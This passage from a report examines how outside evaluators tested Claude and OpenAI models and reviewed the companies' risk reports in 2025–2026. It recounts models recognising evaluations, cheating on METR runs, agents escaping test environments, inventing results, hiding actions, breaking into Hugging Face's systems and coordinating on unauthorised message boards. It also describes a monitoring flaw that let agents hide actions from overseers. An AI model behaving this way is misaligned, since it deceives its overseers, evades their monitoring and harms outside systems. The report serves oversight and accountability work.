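| Identifies which of two conversations is the evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
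| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the second measure. Sonnet 4.5 had shown the opposite pattern in AISI's test the previous September. It mentioned evaluations in 16.6% of cases, compared with 1.6% for Opus 4.1, but was no better than earlier models at identifying them when asked. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises one. An evaluator who saw only the 2.3% might have concluded that awareness was no longer much of a problem.

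Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested at very different rates in Apollo's and AISI's evaluations, probably because they used different tests. The system card gives no figure for Apollo's rate, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Anthropic again tried suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested. The model then behaved modestly worse in some ways, particularly by helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, but its results on other tests changed little. Anthropic concluded that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would have done only slightly worse in its audit, and still substantially better than Opus 4.1. But thezvi points out that the suppression mainly stopped the model from mentioning its awareness and reduced its unspoken awareness much less. The experiment may therefore have understated how much this awareness improved the model's behaviour.

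### Other testers were hurried too

Apollo's short windows were not unusual. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested recent Claude models before release, and both had about a week or less.

| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Access from seven days before launch | Anthropic |
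| Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Opus 4.6 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before launch; testing time not given | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week each for biology and hacking | Anthropic |

These windows are much shorter than usually recommended. miclchen notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. If Apollo had started a test of 20 business days on 26 January, it would have finished on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch.

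Anthropic's own staff also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. So Apollo's lack of time was probably due more to how fast Anthropic was releasing models than to Anthropic's opinion of Apollo.

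AISI still reported results after three working days. It found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models. AISI may have worked this quickly partly because it already had suitable tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models, including Sonnet 4.5, act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The method covers both sabotage and the ability to tell tests from real use, and AISI reported on both for Opus 4.6.

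AISI had similar doubts to Apollo's about its results. It warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the tests. AISI published its findings with these limitations, while Apollo decided that its own did not amount to an assessment. Neither choice was clearly wrong, since AISI's gave readers more information but also made it easier for them to conclude that the model does not commit sabotage, when AISI had only found none in its tests.

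CAISI's hacking tests show that a week can be enough to establish that a model has a capability. CAISI used Opus 4.6 to find previously unknown flaws in open and closed source software, which it planned to report to the software's maintainers. Finding a real flaw demonstrates the capability whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. A short window is a bigger problem when an evaluator needs to show that a model would not behave badly.

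### Counting testers and counting verdicts

The Opus 4.6 system card has a separate section on Apollo, so a count of its outside evaluators would include Apollo. The section contains no verdict, only a statement that readers should learn nothing about the model's alignment from Apollo's work. In another section, on CAISI's biology test, Anthropic explains what CAISI examined but not what it found. The public therefore learned almost nothing from that test, though CAISI may have told Anthropic a great deal.

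The count also depends on which part of the system card one reads. Near the end, Anthropic summarises its "third party assessments" and names only CAISI and AISI. This is a fairer description, since Apollo did not complete an assessment. A list based on access would still include Apollo as a tester, and Opus 4.6 would add as much to Apollo's record as Claude Opus 4, on which Apollo produced a detailed and unfavourable report.

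A similar ambiguity can affect a company's safety argument. In its risk report on Opus 4.6, quoted in a review by METR (2026), Anthropic included "external testing" among the evidence that had revealed no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. This was accurate, within the limits of the tests, if Anthropic meant AISI's testing. But readers who assume that it also meant Apollo's tests will count them as evidence, which Apollo explicitly said they were not.

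The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Anthropic buried Apollo's lack of a result when it should have raised an alarm. The first criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave the result its own heading and opened by saying the work had been inconclusive. The second is stronger, because if a specialist in scheming cannot assess a model with its existing tests, readers should also have less confidence in good results from other tests the model might recognise.

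### What the refusal changed, and what it may have cost

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint. In its account of Apollo's work, the company mentions no delay, new safeguard or change to the model. This is unsurprising, because Apollo had no say over the release, and a refusal to assess a model gives executives no specific fault to fix.

Apollo's refusal did affect what Anthropic could tell the public. If Apollo had reported that it found no egregious misalignment, Anthropic could have quoted a favourable result from the evaluator that had advised against deploying an early Opus 4, even though the test was hurried. Preventing this may have been Apollo's clearest influence on the release, though it did not affect the decision to launch.

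An evaluator that declines to draw conclusions could lose access to a company's next models, because the company decides who tests them. A company that wants a result to publish at launch may prefer testers who always deliver one. If companies chose evaluators on that basis, system cards would gradually include more findings from those willing to draw conclusions from a few days' work.

Apollo and Anthropic showed no sign of a quarrel over Opus 4.6. Apollo helped write the published summary, and Anthropic said it remained interested in further testing with Apollo and others. thezvi worried that Anthropic might be interested only in tests that fit into three days. OpenAI evidently remained willing to work with Apollo, since it gave Apollo access to Astra in the same year and later signed an agreement on deeper access. None of this shows whether Apollo's role in Anthropic's later releases grew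 or shrank. A smaller role would not necessarily be a punishment, because Apollo might prefer to build better tests than run old ones that the newest models recognise.

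## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of four labs' internal models

Apollo had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, the company deployed the model internally before releasing it. The model wrote code, generated data and helped to train other models, sometimes with no human operator. If it had quietly sabotaged some of this work, even a complete assessment in the last days before the launch would have come too late to prevent the damage.

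### Why a test before launch may come too late

METR made this argument in January 2025. Besides theft and misuse by staff, METR worried that a model might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training. A company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But as long as the company keeps the trained model, someone may steal it, so METR considered training much harder to reverse than release.

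METR wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test the model before most of their staff started using it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models.

Most of these dangers depend on the company as well as the model. Two companies could use the same model to write their training code, but one might have people check every change while the other accepted changes automatically. The model would get the same test scores at both companies but be much more dangerous at the second. METR announced in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it would assess the risk from each company "as an entity" instead of focusing on one model. It said the idea had grown out of its work on GPT-5, and told donors it could use about $5 million for these assessments in 2026.

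Apollo Research reached a similar position because it had difficulty testing for scheming. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluation awareness meant outside evaluators needed deeper access, including to the model's internal activity. Apollo also wants outsiders to assess training runs. It accepts that developers will always know more about their own training, but thinks that detecting scheming takes different skills, which an outside organisation could develop and use at several companies. The outsider could also examine secret details and publish only its conclusion. Apollo says this would work only if such assessments became normal across the industry. Apollo would presumably carry out some of them, so it has an interest in the proposal.

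METR itself made the best case for keeping tests before release. Some harms require many people to have access to a model, such as crime by users who are good at getting around its safeguards, or the spread of knowledge about weapons. A company can't know all its customers the way it knows its employees. METR therefore called tests before release "likely a necessary measure", though it wanted to shift the emphasis because companies were neglecting other precautions. A launch also requires executives to make a specific decision. An evaluator who finds a problem the week before can ask them to wait, whereas a general review of a company's practices may not require anyone to decide anything.

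UK AISI suggests a compromise of testing at intervals, including when a model in training outperforms the previous best, when a developer gives a released model new tools, and when outside research makes new uses possible.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to commit sabotage that would contribute to a catastrophe, and asked METR to review the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might impose later. The review was not tied to a launch, and no decision depended on its outcome. Customers had been using Opus 4 since May, and Anthropic had already determined that the model was below the threshold at which the company expected to need such a report.

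METR began its official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the complete text of the report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic also answered a version of METR's assurance checklist.

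METR tried to verify those answers, which it did not do for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few weeks later. It asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written, and Anthropic called for volunteers. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check, but a company that expects its employees to be interviewed has more reason to answer accurately.

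One important answer from Anthropic turned out to be doubtful. The company had first told METR that it put negligible training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the final version, Anthropic says its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

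METR's question led Anthropic to publish a correction that weakened its own argument, which relied partly on the idea that Opus 4 could not plan anything complicated without showing it in its reasoning. METR's final review still included a significant objection that the model might have learned not to write about misaligned goals. Anthropic's correction is better evidence of influence than the correction to a biology test in the gpt-oss review, which made OpenAI's models look less dangerous.

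METR may also have influenced how Anthropic trains its models, but the evidence is weaker. METR recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic says it moved away from such pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 came out less than six weeks after METR began its official review, so Anthropic may well have decided on the change before METR recommended it.

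An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the published version contained three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the published objections were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than the difference between the totals. At METR's request, Anthropic also told the public a little more about the evidence it was keeping secret. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

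Anthropic says it made its later edits in response to both METR and its internal reviewers, and that these focused on clarifying the existing situation "rather than introducing new safeguards".

The pilot also showed that such a review can quickly go out of date. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it found that its argument covered Opus 4.1 but not those two models.

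### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

METR was quicker with Opus 4.6, but its review still could not affect the launch. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026 and gave METR a draft of its sabotage report six days later. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

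METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. This complicates the argument for earlier assessments, because evaluators don't have this evidence before a model's release. METR might have given a less favourable verdict at that stage, although that could have been the right verdict given what anyone knew at the time.

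One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios, which Opus 4.6 might recognise as tests, without examining in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo had declined to assess Opus 4.6 for much the same reason. METR also worried that Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR caught it cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

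METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three of them originally said the model could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left none of the 16 believing it could be done in that time. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and that a small survey would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities anyway.

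Because METR listed the objections it removed after the revision, readers can see roughly what Anthropic fixed.

| METR's objection to the February version | In METR's review of the March version |
|---|---|
| Anthropic paid too little attention to causes of misalignment other than reinforcement learning | Removed |
| Anthropic did not say clearly, in a way others could test, what abilities sabotage would take | Removed |
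| The model may recognise artificial tests | Kept |
| Anthropic had not tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability to hide its reasoning | Kept |
| Another AI developer might use Claude at scale with weaker safeguards | Kept |
| Anthropic overstated the result of its staff survey | Kept |

In all, the revision removed two of METR's eight significant objections and six of its 15 minor ones. Anthropic could have resolved most of these by rewriting. Two of the minor ones, for example, were that Anthropic had made a claim without explaining it, which it could fix by adding an explanation or deleting the claim. Several of the remaining objections called for new experiments, and Anthropic sent its revision only six days after receiving METR's draft. It may have intended to do the experiments later, but the comparison shows only what it could change in those six days.

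Anthropic also persuaded METR to downgrade or withdraw several objections by sending it private information. In one exchange, Anthropic said that its experiments on one sabotage test had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability that the test measured, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. In other cases, readers can see that METR withdrew an objection but can't see the information that persuaded it.

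METR also recommended that Anthropic automatically monitor nearly 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, up from about 10%. METR does not list an increase among the changes it describes, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly credited METR with one. An increase prompted by METR's advice would be much better evidence of influence over safety than the removal of eight objections, because it would require Anthropic to do more than edit a document.

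Under the agreement for this review, Anthropic could veto publication. METR says it rephrased only one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and that none of its major conclusions depended on the information it removed. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review. Anthropic evidently tolerated a fair amount of criticism, though METR had agreed with the company's overall conclusion.

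### The section METR did not find convincing

METR's next review was less favourable. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research and development in any field was very low.

METR published an original and an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on 8 May. Even in the updated version, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR could find the argument inadequate and still think the risk was very low. But while Anthropic had been able to say in October and March that METR agreed with its overall assessment despite some objections, it could not honestly say that METR had found this argument adequate.

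METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as described in the updated review, and recommends reading the original review. The original review better shows what Anthropic would have said without METR's comments, but estimating METR's influence requires both reviews. In this case, the revisions did not change METR's verdict.

The review came late again. METR published it the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, to its time-horizon chart. By then, a better argument about Opus 4.6 would have been little help in judging the risk from Anthropic's strongest model.

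Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The post says that Anthropic's estimate for automated research stayed at "low", though METR had described the February estimate as "very low". Anthropic may therefore have raised that estimate too, or the blogger may have misread the earlier one. The post also says that Anthropic was now less confident in this estimate, partly because its models were doing so well on its best tests that the tests were no longer very informative.

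METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on both subjects, so these changes are in the direction it had been pushing. But Anthropic might have raised its estimates without METR, because its models had also become more capable, and by mid-July its strongest model was one it used only internally. The higher estimates would be better evidence of METR's influence if Anthropic had said that METR's criticism prompted them.

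METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, both more than two months after the report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review when the report appeared. He thought the Trust should at least do so next time.

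### The internal models of four companies

METR tried its plan of assessing whole companies before it reviewed the automated research section. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which models had misbehaved, and told METR they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring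 and found several new weaknesses.

METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on safety or capabilities, and all four appear only as participants. A donor therefore cannot tell from these lists whether, for example, Meta gave METR as much useful information as Anthropic did.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In the public report that followed, METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more independence here than in its review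 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic could have blocked.

The companies still had a good deal of control, because a company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, provided it hadn't yet approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public would have seen the same list of four names. The list therefore shows which companies were willing to grant access and accept what METR was going to publish.

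Companies could also remove or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging removals. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. METR says it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and some of its judgements. One reader commented that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR disclosed these compromises itself and stands by its conclusions.

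The pilot clearly increased what the public knew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR described 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents broke out of test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR drew on private reports from companies as well as public documents and its own tests, so outsiders could not have compiled the whole list.

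It is much harder to find out what the four companies changed afterwards. In its public summary, METR does not say that any of them added a safeguard or restricted internal use because of the pilot. The private reports may have had more effect, since METR could use them to point out weaknesses that would be unwise to publish. But a company that fixed such a weakness would have good reason not to describe the fix publicly.

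METR said in May that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 23 October, it listed only the February to March round on its website. By 20 November, it had added an August to October round to the page for its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it has apparently published the results. METR had staff working inside Anthropic during the same period, so the new round may have focused on one company rather than the same four.

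### Changes that can be traced to METR

Anthropic's correction about training pressure is the clearest change in this record, because METR explains how its question led to a new investigation and then to revised text. But Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team was reviewing the same report and might have raised the issue if METR had not. The two rounds of objections to the sabotage reports mostly affected how well Anthropic explained and supported its claims.

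Preparing for outside review can also lead a company to find problems that its own search missed. Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts and had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained internet access during tests and broke into outside systems. In August 2026 it found a fourth, involving Opus 4.6 in January, "while assembling transcripts to share with METR", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic found this incident itself, but it had to go back to its records because METR was going to see them. It might have found the incident eventually without METR, although it had believed the search was finished.

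METR's reviews could not have delayed or stopped the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, because both models were already on sale when Anthropic gave METR the draft reports. After reading METR's objections, Anthropic could still have limited what Opus 4.6 was allowed to do inside the company, or monitored more of its work. If METR's reviews directly reduced the risk from these models, it was probably through changes like these. Anthropic would not have to announce such changes, and its published reports record almost none.

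## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, August to November 2026

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports mainly using what the company had written or chosen to share, but in the second half of 2026 it gained more direct access to evidence. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, send people to its offices to study how the agents had behaved and why. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies for much longer periods.

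### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they worked there for six days in all. METR took no payment, as usual, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

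On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, which could easily miss agents with less obvious roles. The team pointed out gaps in the data, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. It found these through a simple search for agents that used the main message board where they coordinated. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

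Without the extra days, the report would probably have contained at least one basic mistake. The team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise much of the work.

The team could not use the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also had to ask OpenAI for data because it could not search the company's systems itself, but it spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team's three members could not read so many long transcripts, so they had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though the same model had powered some of the agents under investigation. METR considers its reliance on AI a limitation, because the reading agents made mistakes that the team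 didn't catch for some time.

### What the inquiry left out

On 29 July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions for the inquiry. Six closely resemble questions METR had published for such an inquiry the day before. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

The agreement omitted three other questions that METR had wanted such inquiries to cover: whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and how the company could correct it. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the team investigated neither. It also did not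 assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation, or plans to prevent a repeat.

METR therefore seems to have had a good deal of influence over the inquiry's questions about the incident itself. But the questions about training and safeguards would have been more useful for deciding what OpenAI should change, and OpenAI kept those for its own staff. OpenAI wrote a separate report based partly on the team's findings, and the team did not see it before publication.

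### Redactions and self-restraint

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's public report except the general terms of the inquiry. The team's private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. METR stated on the first page that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

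OpenAI's comments also went beyond confidential information, and the team responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not say this about the new report.

The team also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR says in a footnote that this concern affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redacting, though it stands by its conclusions. It doesn't say which passages changed as a result.

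The team had a respectable reason for this caution, since the public would probably have learned much less if OpenAI had not let anyone in. It also published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But the footnote shows that OpenAI could influence an evaluator without threatening it, because the evaluator hoped companies would keep inviting evaluators in. In its report on four labs' internal models, METR had admitted to a similar concern about its relationships with companies. This time the concern affected an inquiry into a serious failure at a single company.

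### Flaws that OpenAI says it fixed

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside OpenAI on another assignment. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

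They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood have not verified this.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, this is the clearest public case so far of an evaluator's work leading a company to strengthen its safeguards. It is better evidence of influence than the objections Anthropic resolved by rewriting its risk reports, because OpenAI had to change a working system. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time, so its staff might have found some of the flaws themselves, but the researchers found them first. However, the change was unrelated to a release.

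The publication terms were stricter than in the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary more than two months later. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. Some secrecy was reasonable, because details of the flaws might have helped someone exploit them.

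### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs and, according to Reuters, wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

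A few days later, OpenAI gave a more detailed and narrower position. It said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their own findings, but it also wanted scope and access agreed before testing and companies to be able to protect sensitive information. Under such an agreement, an assessor who wants to look into a project outside the scope may first have to renegotiate, whereas an employee can usually just ask a colleague about it. Much of the later argument about OpenAI came from the difference between Altman's phrase and these conditions.

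That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs, and protection from retaliation, which could be as simple as not inviting an evaluator back. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face inquiry shows why such protection matters, although METR was worried about discouraging the whole industry and did not say that OpenAI had threatened it.

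### The dispute over who controls publication

Both companies privately asked for more control than their chief executives' promises suggested. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

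The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the people said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. The second restriction would be particularly awkward for METR and Apollo, which both work with several developers. A complete ban evidently did not take effect, since METR had agreements with both companies by mid-November.

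It is hard to protect trade secrets without also hiding evidence about risk. For example, an evaluator might think a model is dangerous because of how the company trained it, while the company considers that method its most valuable secret. If the company removes the method from the report, the public can't judge the reason for the evaluator's warning.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

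These replies do not really contradict the report. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI was describing its position after the talks had been under way for some time. A company that can redact whatever it considers confidential can also have a lot of control over a report without approving every word. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter.

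### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices.

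Anthropic cannot veto these publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

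Press reports list customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) as sensitive, but they differ on what the restriction means. Reuters says that METR cannot see this material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the same news, treats all three as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. METR might miss a risk that comes from the design if it cannot see the architecture at all, but if the restriction is only on publishing it, the public at least has METR's judgement.

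The terms are clearly better than those for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, when Anthropic could have blocked the review. METR asked then that future agreements not include such a veto, and seven months later it had an agreement with Anthropic without one. METR probably deserves some credit, since it asked for the change and negotiated the contract. Amodei had also publicly promised evaluators their independence, and the open letter made it harder for Anthropic to offer its best-known evaluator less. The press may have mattered less, because Anthropic's position had reportedly softened five days before the story about the dispute appeared. However, reporters may already have been asking questions by then.

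Few evaluators have these rights. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio, which also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as an evaluator and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

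Anthropic says that outsiders who evaluate the most advanced models need to be free to publish their observations without prior restrictions. Its first tier does not meet that standard. Anthropic may have a practical reason to start new evaluators there, since it has to learn whether it can trust them with secrets. But an evaluator that hopes to reach a higher tier also has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which decides who moves up.

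Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's evaluators also work on site, but they have less authority than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can only advise Anthropic and publish what it finds.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each evaluator has its own task. Apollo's is to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

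Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage the models to subvert the company's control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and one on the other three. For the first stage, OpenAI will let it use some unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to the training, monitoring systems, and examples of behaviour those systems have flagged.

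This could help with the problem that stopped Apollo from assessing Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo can also look at what OpenAI's models did during ordinary work, when they had less reason to think they were being tested. Training records may show whether OpenAI rewarded deception by accident, which no number of conversations with the finished model could reliably establish. The agreement gives Apollo something it had publicly argued for in May, outside assessment of training runs, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons for agreeing.

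METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by earning rewards. It can sample checkpoints and examine records from training and monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within that one run. The study partly addresses how bad behaviour arises in training, which the Hugging Face inquiry left out. It also lets METR work well before launch, as METR has wanted to do since early 2025.

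However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is more limited than METR had proposed. Under METR's proposal, an alignment assessment would cover a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems. A single training run is a narrow place to look for incidents at a company with many models in use. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

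Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's models more directly than the other three, because the people training the models will receive its findings, but counting it as the same kind of independent check would be misleading.

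### What Apollo can learn and what it can publish

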